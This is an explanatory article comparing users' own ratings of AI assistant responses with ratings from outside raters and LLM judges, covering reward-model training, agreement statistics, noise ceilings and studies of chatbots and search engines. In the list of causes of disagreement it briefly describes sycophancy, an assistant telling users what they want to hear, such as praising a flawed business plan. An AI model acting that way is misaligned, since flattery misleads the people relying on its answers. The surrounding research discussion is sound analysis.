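# Users' own ratings and outside raters' ratings of the same AI assistant responses

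## Who rates a response, and how disagreement is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that answer requests in conversation. The companies that build them use ratings to train them towards responses people like and to test whether a new version is better than the old one. A user rating, which research papers often call first-party, comes from the person who wrote the prompt (the request) and held the conversation. An outside rating, which papers call third-party, comes from someone who did not write the prompt. Most outside raters are crowd workers or contractors. Some are expert raters, chosen for their skill in the subject or paid to check facts carefully. An LLM judge is a language model used as an outside rater. To measure how much users and outside raters disagree, researchers have both rate the same response or pair of responses.

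In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One participant had asked, "Should I watch them in one sitting or split them across a few evenings". One response said this depended on the running time and asked what "them" referred to. The other came from a model with access to notes about the participant, including a plan to watch the Spider-Man trilogy starring Tom Holland, and it recommended watching one film a night over three evenings. The participant slightly preferred the second response. An outside rater with only the query for context would think the second response had made up the three films, and could reasonably choose the first.

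### From comparisons to an assistant

Developers mostly collect pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to one prompt and says which is better. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, which assigns each response a numerical score. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, converts two scores r₁ and r₂ into a predicted chance that a rater prefers the first response: exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the predicted chances fit the raters' choices. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses. Alternatively, they skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons.

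*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that data companies such as Scale AI, Appen and Outlier supply many of the comparisons. Even when the prompts come from real users, those users usually do not judge the responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets whose prompts came mainly from real conversations. Four outside annotators judged each pair of responses in MultiPref, and three to five did so in HelpSteer2. It is standard to reduce such judgments to the majority's choice before training.

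*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site where visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models, vote for the better response and only then learn the models' names. The site gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month. These votes are user ratings, and experts have since relabelled some of them.

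### Why the user and the outsider disagree

At least five things can pull the two verdicts apart, and a bare count of disagreements mixes them all together.

- The user's own inconsistency. People who see the same response twice do not always judge it the same way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method above), looked for repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. One person had scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. No outside rater, however good, could have predicted that. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, or put an opinion together on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

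- Personal taste. Zhang and colleagues sorted the pairs on which annotators had disagreed by the likely cause, often assigning more than one. The level of detail played a part in 38% of these pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and formatting in 20% and 32%. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words on the factors to weigh and another wrote 53. Neither length is a mistake.

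- Context the rater lacks. Prompts that left the task open accounted for 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2: each response had answered a different, valid reading. The user normally knows which reading they meant. These annotators were all outsiders disagreeing with one another, so the figures indicate how often a prompt leaves room for doubt and cannot tell how often an outsider guesses the user's meaning wrong.

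- The rater's greater care or expertise. A user who asks for a proof or a medical explanation often cannot spot the error in it. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), in-house annotators with several rounds of training and people hired from the general public labelled the same 209 comparisons. The trained group's verdicts matched an AI system's labels 64% of the time and the public group's 44%. Nobody checked which labels were correct, so the gap demonstrates only that training changes verdicts. Care can also run the other way, since a tired contractor may simply guess.

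- The user's liking for answers that flatter or suit them. Someone who asks whether their business plan is sound may give top marks to the response that admires it, while a rater with no stake in the business prefers the one that found the hole in the budget. Researchers call an assistant's habit of telling people what they want to hear sycophancy.

Which rating to trust depends on why the user and the outside rater disagree. If the disagreement comes from taste or missing context, the user's rating is the better guide to what the user needed. If it comes from expertise or flattery, the outside rater's is better, at least where there are facts to check. If the user was merely inconsistent, there is no reason to prefer either. Zhang and colleagues concluded that over 75% of the disagreements they studied involved matters such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt, which suggests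 that plain error accounts for a smaller share. However, the researchers judged the causes themselves, and three of them who sorted the same 50 pairs from each dataset agreed only moderately.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Calculating it requires a rule for ties. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of responses, two students to a pair, with the option of no preference. The two verdicts matched on 59% of pairs. When the researchers also counted as agreement every pair on which at least one student had no preference, the rate rose to 81%.

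A raw rate also includes the matches that guessing would produce. Suppose a user and an outside rater each judge 100 pairs, every pair consisting of a long response and a short one, and both like long responses:

| | Outsider picks long | Outsider picks short |
|---|---|---|
| User picks long | 78 | 10 |
| User picks short | 10 | 2 |

The two judges agree on 80 pairs out of 100, and each picks the long response 88% of the time. If they chose independently at random at those rates, they would both pick long on 77.4% of pairs (0.88 × 0.88) and both pick short on 1.4% (0.12 × 0.12), so they would agree on 78.9% by chance. Cohen's kappa, the most common form of chance-corrected agreement, divides the judges' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). Their kappa is (0.80 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.05, where 0 is chance and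 1 is perfect agreement. If each judge had picked long and short equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

Kappa therefore depends on how a researcher records the verdicts. If the 100 verdicts above were recorded as "left" or "right", with the long response on a random side of the screen, each judge would choose left about half the time, and kappa would be near 0.60 for the same choices. That figure shows that the two usually want the same response, while the lower kappa above shows that the outsider's verdicts barely help identify when this user wanted the short one. Published kappas also vary widely at similar rates of agreement. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), LLM judges agreed with each other on 78% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.39. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), an LLM judge matched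 the human majority on 81.3% of 400 comparisons of caregivers' replies, with a kappa of 0.64. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators gave all 400 items the same label on one question. Chance agreement is then 100%, and kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 and human judges agreed over 80% of the time, and equated this with the agreement between humans. Claims like this are hard to interpret without knowing how often each verdict was given and how ties were treated.

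Cohen's kappa has several relatives. Fleiss' kappa covers more than two judges, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and graded scales. Weighted kappa penalises a judge less for a near miss than for a reversal. Zhang and colleagues used it for their annotators and found values of 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. Outside raters are therefore some way from agreeing with each other, even before their ratings are compared with users' own.

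When people give scores instead of choices, researchers often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a user scores three responses 90, 70 and 50 and an outsider scores them 60, 40 and 20, their Pearson correlation is 1, even though they differ by 30 points on every response. Spearman's correlation compares only the rank order. Correlations between averages can be very high even when individual judgments are unreliable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people react to advertisements inside chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human data into random halves and recomputed the overall preferences in each. The halves correlated at 0.966 and 0.975 in the study's two conditions. The paper cautions that these figures don't measure how well a judge could do on a single comparison. Outsiders might therefore rank two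 assistants just as users do and still often miss what a particular user wanted.

### The noise ceiling

Users do not always rate the same response the same way twice, so even a perfect outside rater would not always agree with them. The highest agreement that any rater could reach is called the noise ceiling. Researchers calculate it from retest agreement, the rate at which a person gives the same verdict when asked again later.

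Suppose that in every pair one response truly suits the user better, and that both the user and the outsider are trying to name it. The user succeeds with probability a and the outsider with probability b, and their slips are independent. They agree if both are right or if both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For a flawless rater b is 1, and the expression shrinks to a. The ceiling is the user's own reliability. Nobody can observe a directly, but a user who judges the same pair twice acts as their own outside rater, so that b equals a and the retest agreement t is

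t = a² + (1 − a)²

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2t − 1 = 4a² − 4a + 1 = (2a − 1)². Taking the root for which a is at least one half,

a = (1 + √(2t − 1)) / 2

Liu and colleagues also derived a more general formula for agreement between an annotator and the expert who checks their work, which reduces to the agreement formula here when the annotator pays full attention. Psychologists who study choice use a closely related model, the true and error model, which treats each observed choice as a mixture of a real preference and a slip.

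*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a retest in which ten of the participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, so t, the retest agreement, is 0.68, and a, the chance that a user picks the right response, is (1 + √(2t − 1))/2 = 0.80. A rater who always picked the right response would therefore match these users 80% of the time, and a rater as noisy as the users would match them 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04). A rater who picks the right response with probability b would match them with probability 0.2 + 0.6b, so an outside rater who agreed with them on 62% of pairs would be picking the right response 70% of the time.

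The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is higher than the retest rate. Where participants had called one response "much better", they repeated their choice 73.9% of the time (34 of 46). The researchers describe their reward model, which is 72.8% accurate on such pairs, as approaching that consistency, but the formula gives a ceiling of about 85%, some 12 points above the model's accuracy. Where participants had said only "slightly better", they repeated their choice 58.6% of the time (17 of 29), which implies a ceiling of about 71%.

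With only 75 comparisons, sampling error alone means the true retest rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 78%, which puts the ceiling between about 69% and 87%. The real uncertainty is wider because only ten people supplied the answers. All 75 comparisons had also started as definite preferences, so a participant who answered "about the same" the second time counted as inconsistent despite not changing sides, which lowers the retest rate.

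These count as user ratings because the participants had written the queries, but they had not received these responses in the original conversations. The researchers had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 write a new pair for each query, one response with access to personal notes and one without. They kept the 15 pairs per person with the largest differences that the notes could explain. It is unknown whether people are as consistent about ordinary pairs, which may differ less or in other ways.

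Larger samples exist for other kinds of judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had scored two near-identical exchanges. In 136 of them, about 20%, the scores differed by 15 points or more out of 100. The same table gives an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 cases, which is hard to reconcile with four in five differing by less than 15, so the count is probably the safer figure. The 20% can't be cleanly converted into a retest rate for comparisons, because a 15-point shift in one score may not reverse a choice between two responses, and a smaller shift can.

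The students in the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev judged their 720 pairs in two formats at different times, once by choosing between the responses and once by scoring each response separately. A student's choice matched the one implied by their own scores 60% of the time, or 88% if a tie in either format counted as a match. Two different students gave identical verdicts in the choice format 59% of the time, so changing the format reduced agreement about as much as changing the student. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two responses were, and their answers were stable after a long delay. People seem to judge similarity more consistently than preference.

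The calculation also depends on several assumptions, the most doubtful of which is that every pair is equally hard. If users instead always repeated their preference on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 64%, they would still repeat their verdict 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.32). But a flawless rater would also match them only 68% of the time, because random choices can't be predicted. The model of Liu and colleagues gives these figures if people either judge a pair carefully and never waver, or pay no attention and answer at random. A retest rate of 68% is therefore compatible with any ceiling between 68% and 80%. Treating the "much better" and "slightly better" pairs separately lowers the estimate only from 80% to 79%, which is mild evidence for the upper end, though a participant's stated strength of preference is a crude guide to how hard a pair was.

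Rating errors may also not be independent. If length and neat headings sway both the user and the outsider, they will agree more often than the formula predicts, even when neither has reported the user's real preference. Similarly, a user who makes the same mistake twice looks more reliable than they are. Preferences must also stay the same between the two sessions. One participant in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked about a presentation due the next day, and someone judging the two answers three days later would no longer need either.

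Finally, the formula is based on the assumption that both people are trying to report the same preference. An outsider who has different tastes or lacks the context is reporting something else, which lowers b in the formula. If the outsider reliably wants the opposite of what the user wants, b falls below one half. The ceiling accounts only for the user's inconsistency, so if a study finds agreement well below it, the gap is real, but researchers still have to work out which of the other four sources produced it.

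## Conversations rated by the user and then by outsiders

The most direct way to measure the gap between users' and outsiders' ratings is to have people talk to a system and rate the conversation, then have outsiders rate a record of it on the same scales. Researchers have done this with chatbots, search assistants and an on-screen character that makes small talk, none of which resembles a current AI assistant. The chatbots date from 2020 and 2021, and human operators supplied the replies of the on-screen character and one search assistant.

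### Acted conversations with empathetic chatbots

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) write in *Online vs Offline* that they knew of only one public dataset in which the people who talked to the chatbots also rated them. This dataset, iEval, contains 1,920 dialogues between crowd workers and four chatbots. Each worker received an emotion and a description of a situation, played a person in that situation for a six-turn conversation, and then rated the chatbot on five-point scales for politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and making sense. They also gave the dialogue one of three overall grades. Half of the 480 situations were pleasant and half unpleasant.

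In October 2023 the researchers had new crowd workers read the same dialogues and answer the same questions, with three workers per dialogue. They rejected 244 of the 964 submitted assignments for suspicious speed or contradictory answers. To supply the 5,760 sets of ratings, the remaining 720 assignments must have covered eight dialogues each. Assignments took 7.6 minutes on average, so outsiders spent just under a minute reading and rating each dialogue.

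These crowd workers barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall grade). Across individual dialogues, their ratings correlated with the users' at 0.32. The researchers also gave the transcripts to GPT-4, with instructions they had written earlier for approximating users' ratings, and its scores correlated with the users' at 0.58. Based on the squares of these correlations, the crowd workers' ratings account for about a tenth of the variation in users' ratings, and GPT-4's scores for about a third.

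Noise may explain much of the crowd workers' weak correlation with users' ratings. An alpha of 0.11 means, roughly, that 11% of the variation in one outsider's grades reflects differences between dialogues that other outsiders also notice, and the other 89% is specific to that rater. Averaging three raters keeps the shared part and cuts the rest to a third, or about 30% of the original variation. The shared part then makes up 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.30), or 27%, of the variation in the average. The average's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of that share, 0.52. If the reported 0.32 comes from averages of three, the outsiders' shared view correlates with the users' ratings at about 0.32 / 0.52 = 0.62, which is close to GPT-4's figure.

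The estimate is sensitive to alpha, and would be 0.70 with an alpha of 0.08 and 0.54 with an alpha of 0.15. Still, it suggests that GPT-4 did better mainly because it was more consistent than a hurried crowd worker, and that a panel of several dozen such workers per dialogue would have done about as well. The users' ratings are also noisy, and the study includes no retest, so we can't tell how far 0.6 is below the noise ceiling.

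The users were also acting. They had no problem of their own that the chatbot could help with or misunderstand, so they largely lacked one of the main things a user knows and an outsider doesn't. Ratings from people talking about their own troubles might differ more from outsiders' ratings.

### Agreement on a dialogue and agreement on a chatbot

When Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the same ratings by system instead of comparing them dialogue by dialogue, the Pearson correlation between users and outsiders rose from 0.32 to 0.97. The reported p-values are consistent with eight data points, presumably one for each of the four chatbots in pleasant and in unpleasant situations. Each point would then average scores from 240 dialogues.

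Outsiders' average ratings agree so well with users' because independent errors cancel. Suppose an outsider's rating typically differs from the user's by one point, sometimes above and sometimes below. The average of 240 ratings will be off by about 1/√240, or 0.06 points, so if users rate two chatbots half a point apart, outsiders' averages will rank them in the same order nearly every time. Errors that all outsiders share don't cancel. If outsiders consistently give more credit than users do for long replies, a chatbot that writes long replies will score too high no matter how many dialogues the researchers collect.

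Even the averages may not put similar systems in the right order. The Spearman correlation, which is based only on rank, was 0.61 and not statistically significant (p = 0.11). With eight data points, the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.2 and 0.9. A high Pearson correlation and a moderate Spearman correlation occur together when a few systems score far from the rest, because raters agree on the large differences while the order of the close systems remains uncertain. GPT-4's Pearson and Spearman correlations were 0.99 and 0.83, but eight data points are too few to establish that it ranked the systems better than people did.

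A developer can therefore use outsiders' average ratings to tell when one chatbot is much better than another. The averages are less reliable for choosing between two similar versions. The per-dialogue figures matter if the developer wants to know which users left unhappy.

The researchers also used an analysis of variance to test which features of the experiment affected the ratings. Its F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and an F near 1 means no detectable effect.

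| What might affect the rating | Users | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot it was | F = 257.9, p < 0.001 | F = 85.1, p < 0.001 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant situation | F = 43.2, p < 0.001 | F = 0.87, p = 0.35 |
| Whether the chatbots' differences depended on the situation | F = 9.8, p < 0.001 | F = 1.43, p = 0.23 |

Noise alone would weaken every effect. The effect of the chatbot fell to a third of its size in the outsiders' ratings. If the effect of the situation had shrunk in the same proportion, its F would have been about 14, which is still highly significant, but the effect disappeared. This rough comparison suggests that the outsiders were missing something specific, because the users' ratings depended on whether the situation they had acted out was a happy one and the outsiders' ratings didn't.

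### Real questions put to a human search assistant

In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022), 51 students and staff at a university brought their own questions to a Chinese-language chat platform over 45 days. Another 25 people played the assistant, with instructions to imitate an AI system and answer from what they found online instead of from their own knowledge. After each conversation, the user graded every reply from 0 to 4, where 3 meant satisfied and 4 highly satisfied, and then graded the conversation as a whole. The researchers collected 1,131 conversations.

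Nine annotators, in groups of three, later graded conversations in the same way. They had been trained and told to put themselves in the user's place. Where the three disagreed, the researchers had each annotator reconsider alone, and then again after seeing the other two's original grades. For whole conversations, the three then met and talked until they agreed, with a few exceptions. As a cheaper alternative to the meeting, one of the researchers read the annotators' written reasons and decided on a grade.

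The table gives the results for whole conversations. Kappa measures agreement among the three annotators on the five grades, and the other columns compare their median grade with the user's.

| Stage | Kappa among annotators | Same grade as user | Same grade, with 3 and 4 merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grades | −0.13 | 33.3% | 61.6% |
| After reconsidering alone | 0.18 | 31.4% | 61.6% |
| After seeing the others' grades | 0.40 | 35.8% | 64.2% |
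| After discussion | 0.96 | 34.6% | 62.9% |
| Decision by a senior annotator | – | 37.7% | 66.0% |

Agreement was slightly higher on single replies than on whole conversations. The annotators' original grades matched the user's on 38.7% of replies, or 68.3% with the top two grades merged. Merging raises agreement so much at both levels because users and annotators often disagreed about whether a good answer deserved a 3 or a 4, which reflects how they used the scale more than the quality of the answer.

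The 33% and 62% are probably too pessimistic for ordinary conversations. In the researchers' separate analysis of the original grades, the user's grade matched the annotators' in 62% of conversations where all three had independently chosen the same grade, and matched the majority's in 48% of those where two agreed and one differed. The paper also reports that in more than 85% of cases the annotators were either unanimous or split two to one with the odd grade one step away. Overall agreement should then be at least 0.85 × 48%, or 41%, even if the user never matched in the remaining cases. So the 33% must describe a harder set, most likely conversations that went to revision because the annotators had disagreed.

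This would also explain how kappa could begin below zero. If no group of three annotators is unanimous, at most one of the three pairs in each group agrees, so agreement is at most 33%. Chance agreement would be at least that high when most grades fall on two or three neighbouring values. The starting kappa of −0.13 would then result from selecting the disputed cases, and would not measure how well trained annotators agree in general.

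When outside raters agreed unanimously without discussion, their rating matched the user's 91% of the time, with grades 3 and 4 merged. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance if most users were satisfied. When one rater dissented, the user agreed with the majority 68% of the time and with the dissenter 22%. With the grades reduced to satisfied or not, users sided with the dissenter in 36% of split cases. The researchers concluded that majority voting throws away opinions that many users share.

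### Why consensus among raters is not accuracy about the user

The published percentages for whole conversations all correspond to whole numbers out of 159. Discussion raised kappa from −0.13 to 0.96, and afterward the annotators' grade matched the user's on 55 conversations, up from 53.

Suppose a user gave a conversation a 1 because each reply took minutes to arrive. Three annotators read the finished transcript, grade it 2, 3 and 4, then discuss it and settle on 3. They now agree, but their median grade was already 3, so they are no closer to the user's rating. Discussion can remove differences in how annotators read a transcript or use the scale, but it can't supply information that none of them has, such as how long the user waited. Taking the median had already removed most of the individual quirks, so discussion had little left to improve.

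Annotators may also have changed some of their grades because others persuaded them. When two annotators agreed and the third gave a different grade, the group moved towards the third's grade more often if it was lower than if it was higher. Chu and colleagues suggest that an annotator who gives a low grade has usually noticed a fault and can point to it.

Discussion helped a little on a different test. The researchers paired conversations by the same user, one that had satisfied the user (grade 3 or 4) and one that hadn't, and checked whether the annotators' grades identified the satisfying one. Guessing would be right half the time. The annotators' original grades were right 65% of the time, and their grades after discussion were right 69% of the time. A model that combined the annotators' grades for single replies with the user's behaviour, especially when the user chose to stop, reached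 70% without any discussion.

When the researchers scored each conversation by the median of the user's own reply grades, those grades succeeded 86% of the time. This is the study's closest equivalent to a noise ceiling, but it is inflated, because users had graded the replies moments before they graded the whole conversation and probably had those grades in mind. Even so, the gap between 69% and 86% is too large for a better-run discussion to close.

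The researchers also compared all pairs of conversations that the same user had graded differently, so it didn't matter whether the user was generous or strict. The annotators' original grades matched the user's ordering in 71% or 77% of pairs, depending on how the researchers combined the three annotators' grades. The higher figure came from ranking the two conversations by each annotator's grades and then combining the three rankings. For example, if the annotators graded one conversation 3, 2, 3 and the other 3, 3, 4, the middle grades tie at 3, but two of the three annotators graded the second higher. After the annotators discussed their grades, the figures were 71% and 72%. Reaching a consensus seems to have erased some small differences that had matched the users' preferences.

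### Where the grades were furthest apart

In 33 conversations the user's grade and the annotators' differed by at least two points, and the user had given the lower grade in 29 of them. Part of this imbalance could come from the method. A single user's low grade stands as it is, whereas one annotator's low grade disappears if the other two are content. But the users' comments, which they could leave after each conversation, point to real faults that the annotators had missed or forgiven:

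- In eight conversations the user found the replies too short to be useful, and in three too long.
- In two each, the replies didn't really address the question, were one-sided, or arrived too slowly.
- One user each complained of an aggressive tone, out-of-date information, a disorganised answer and a failure to ask a clarifying question.
- In eight the user left no explanation.

Length therefore accounts for 11 of the 21 explained cases. How much detail someone wants depends partly on their taste and partly on what they already know, and neither appears in the transcript. The slow replies are a clearer example of context that outsiders lacked. A careful outsider could have noticed the aggressive tone, but would still not have known how much it bothered the user. In the four conversations where the annotators gave the lower grade, they found the replies too short in two and off the point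 in one. In the fourth, the user noticed the same weakness as the annotators but still gave a high grade.

The causes may have changed since the study. People typing answers by hand tend to be brief and slow, while current assistants reply quickly and often at length. A similar study today would probably find more complaints about long answers than short ones. The study's 51 users were also all from one university, and almost all were between 18 and 35.

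Chu and colleagues recommend that outside annotators judge single replies, use two or three grades instead of five, and give reasons for their grades. They think a gap between annotators' and users' ratings remains because annotators cannot know the user's situation and mood.

Fu, Yilmaz and Lipani (2022) examined the same practice in *Evaluating the Cranfield Paradigm for Conversational Search Systems*. The Cranfield paradigm is the long-established custom in search research of having hired assessors judge results on users' behalf. The conversations in the study used material from SQuAD, a collection of questions about set passages of text, so the users' questions were less personal than those on the Chinese platform. According to the summary by Chu and colleagues, users and crowd workers agreed only weakly on satisfaction, but their ratings followed similar patterns. The weak agreement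 suggests that users and outsiders rate responses differently even when the questions aren't about the user's own life.

### When outsiders can see the user

A transcript leaves out the user's face and voice, so outsiders' ratings might come somewhat closer to the user's if they could watch the conversation. Komatani, Takeda and Okada (2023), in *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators*, tested this with recordings of people in Japan chatting for 15 to 20 minutes with an animated character about subjects such as travel and films. A human operator in another room chose the character's lines. Immediately afterwards, 60 of the participants watched their own recording and rated how much they had enjoyed each exchange on a seven-point scale. Five annotators watched the same videos and rated how much the participant seemed to be enjoying the conversation.

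For the average participant, the correlation between their own ratings and the annotators' average ratings was 0.43. It ranged from 0.01 to 0.79, so the annotators' ratings matched the rises and falls in some participants' ratings closely and had almost no relation to others'. The researchers calculated each correlation within one person's conversation, so a participant's tendency to rate everything high or low doesn't affect it.

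An 18-item questionnaire covered the conversation as a whole, including whether it was boring, awkward or friendly. Across 155 participants, the average answer correlated with the annotators' average at 0.34. Agreement was highest on whether the conversation was unsatisfying (0.38) or engrossing (0.35), and close to zero on whether it was positive (0.09) or cooperative (0.07).

Noise in the annotators' ratings can't be the main explanation for the low correlation here. Their averages had a Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of a group's combined ratings, of 0.81 to 0.88. This isn't comparable with Krippendorff's alpha, which describes single ratings, but for five annotators it corresponds to a reliability of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 each, against about 0.1 for the crowd workers who read the chatbot dialogues. Applying the earlier correction with a reliability of 0.85 raises the correlation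 only from 0.34 to 0.37. The five annotators shared a clear impression of how the conversation had gone, but it differed from the participant's. Inconsistency in the participants' own ratings also lowers the correlation by an unknown amount.

Komatani and colleagues argue that outsiders form simpler impressions of a conversation than its participants do. They used principal component analysis, which looks for the fewest underlying dimensions that can reproduce a set of answers. One dimension, roughly whether the conversation was good or bad, accounted for 79% of the variation in the annotators' answers to the 18 items and 48% in the participants'. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference because the annotators' answers were averaged across five people, while the participants' were not. Averaging removes random variation on single items, which makes the items correlate more strongly.

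Other results from the study suggest that the annotators could judge little beyond what the participants displayed. Participants and annotators both filled in a personality questionnaire about the participant, and their answers correlated at 0.49 for extraversion, which shows in conversation, but at 0.06 for agreeableness. The annotators agreed with each other somewhat more about the enjoyment of participants who described themselves as agreeable, perhaps because such people take more trouble to show what they feel (agreeableness correlated at −0.26 with the spread of the annotators' marks). This doesn't mean that the annotators judged agreeable people's enjoyment more accurately.

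In earlier work, the same group found that machine learning models predict the annotators' marks better than the participants' own. The models receive video and sound, as the annotators did. Adding physiological signals, which an onlooker can't see, helped the models predict the participants' marks better. A model can therefore predict outside labels accurately partly because those labels contain only what an observer can perceive.

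### Judging a summary and having to use it

Outsiders may be judging something different from what the user judges, even when they have all the evidence. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had 39 crowd workers improve a language model's summaries of news articles. In each session, a worker corrected ten summaries one at a time, and the model received the corrected versions as examples for the next one. The researchers ran 20 sessions with each of four models. They then had 18 other workers rate the models' drafts for 100 of the articles. Three workers rated each draft on whether it was consistent with the article, relevant and coherent.

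Users and outside raters favoured different models. Both models below were versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and TextBabbage was much smaller than the other.

| | TextDavinci | TextBabbage |
|---|---|---|
| Users: helpfulness (out of 5) | 4.20 | 3.40 |
| Users: words changed per summary | 12.4 | 16.3 |
| Outsiders: consistent with the article | 65% | 89% |
| Outsiders: relevance (out of 5) | 4.07 | 4.15 |
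| Outsiders: coherence (out of 5) | 4.70 | 4.51 |

The likely reason is that TextBabbage copied from the articles. The average word in its summaries belonged to a copied stretch of about 16 words, compared with about 4 for TextDavinci. A sentence copied from an article is nearly always consistent with it, so TextBabbage did very well on the question about consistency. The workers who had to turn the drafts into good summaries had more to do on TextBabbage's, adding about 12 words to the average draft, compared with about 7 for TextDavinci's.

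As a session went on, users had to edit TextDavinci's summaries less and TextBabbage's summaries more, which suggests that the larger model was learning from their corrections. Outside raters who judge one summary at a time cannot take this improvement into account.

This is weaker evidence of a gap than the studies in which users and outsiders filled in the same form. The users' helpfulness ratings covered a whole session, while the outsiders rated individual drafts for specific qualities, so both groups could have been right. The difference in relevance between the two models is also within the margin of error, and the difference in helpfulness wasn't statistically significant, although the difference in the number of words changed was. Still, the experiment shows that a developer who chose a model based on outsiders' consistency ratings would have picked the one that gave users the most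 work.

In another task, users wrote metaphors with a model's help. They were most satisfied with what they wrote with TextDavinci, while outsiders gave the highest marks to sentences written with a different version of GPT-3. None of those differences was significant, and only 32 users and seven outside raters took part.

Lee and colleagues speculated that later chat models, which developers train for conversation, have partly closed the gap between how well a model scores on its own and how well it works with a person, but they offered no data. The kind of copying that helped TextBabbage should be less of a problem in stronger models. An outside rater would still not know how much the user already knew or how long an answer they had wanted.

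## Search engines: people judging their own queries and other people's

When a user and an outside rater disagree about a response, their ratings alone don't show whose judgment is better. Search engine researchers, who have long relied on hired assessors, faced this problem before chat assistant developers did. In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) addressed it by deliberately making one set of search results worse and checking which raters noticed.

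Findings about search ratings carry over only partly to assistants, because a search engine returns a ranked list of links and an assistant writes a reply. A list can cover several readings of a query. Ten results for "jaguar speed" can cover both the animal and the car, whereas a written reply often settles on one. If an outside rater guesses the wrong meaning, the mistake therefore probably affects the rating of a list less than the rating of a reply. Two lists also differ little in tone or formatting, which cause many disagreements about chatbot replies. On the other hand, a query is often only a few words long, so an outsider learns less from it than from most prompts.

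### Deliberately worse results

Seven times over 19 weeks, the researchers invited a large pool of paid assessors in the United States to submit a query from their own Google history that they had typed for personal reasons. The researchers used the resulting 23,530 queries in six experiments over the next seven weeks.

Each query in an experiment went to its owner (the person who had submitted it) and to five other assessors drawn at random from the same pool. Each assessor saw two lists of ten results side by side and chose the one they would prefer if they had issued the query, or said they had no preference. Nobody told them which queries were their own, so owners could recognise them only from memory, up to six months after submitting them. The same people acted as owners for some queries and outsiders for others, so a gap between the two can't come from hiring more skilled people for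 one group. The researchers put the better list on a random side of the screen to keep the left-side bias that Thomas, Kazai and colleagues found among hired labellers in *The Crowd is Made of People* (2022) from favouring one list.

To know in advance which list was better, Chouldechova and Mease assumed that Google's ordering is, on average, better than any rearrangement of it.

| Experiment | Better list | Worse list |
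|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | Google's 1st result, then its 42nd to 50th |
| 2 | Google's top ten | The same, with two results from places 2–5 swapped with two from places 6–10 |
| 3 | Google's top ten | The same, with the 11th and 12th results inserted in second and third place |
| 4 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | The same, with the 21st result inserted in fifth place |
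| 5 | Google's top ten | Google's top ten for the query without its third word |

The first four experiments used the same random sample of 5,000 queries. The fifth used all 4,870 queries of five or more words and shortened them, for example from "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" to "Chase Freedom double warranty". The worse list is only worse on average. The 42nd result might be the right page for a particular query's owner, so even a perfect judge would sometimes pick the "wrong" list.

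Choosing the better list scored +1, no preference scored 0 and choosing the worse list scored −1, so the mean score is the share of correct choices minus the share of wrong ones. Owners had a higher mean than outsiders in all five experiments, but the gaps were small, from 0.003 to 0.049. The mean scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.37. A gap of 0.049 could arise if five judgments in every 100 moved from "no preference" to the better list, or if two or three moved from the worse list to the better one. The gap came mainly from owners choosing "no preference" less often in Experiment 1, and from owners choosing the worse list less often in Experiment 5.

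To test whether chance could explain the gaps, the researchers subtracted the outsiders' average score on each query from the owner's score, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the mean difference:

mean difference ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the differences) / √(number of queries)

The claim that owners did better in all five experiments has firm support only in Experiments 1, 2 and 5, where the interval excluded zero. Chance could easily have produced the results in Experiments 3 and 4, where the interval included zero.

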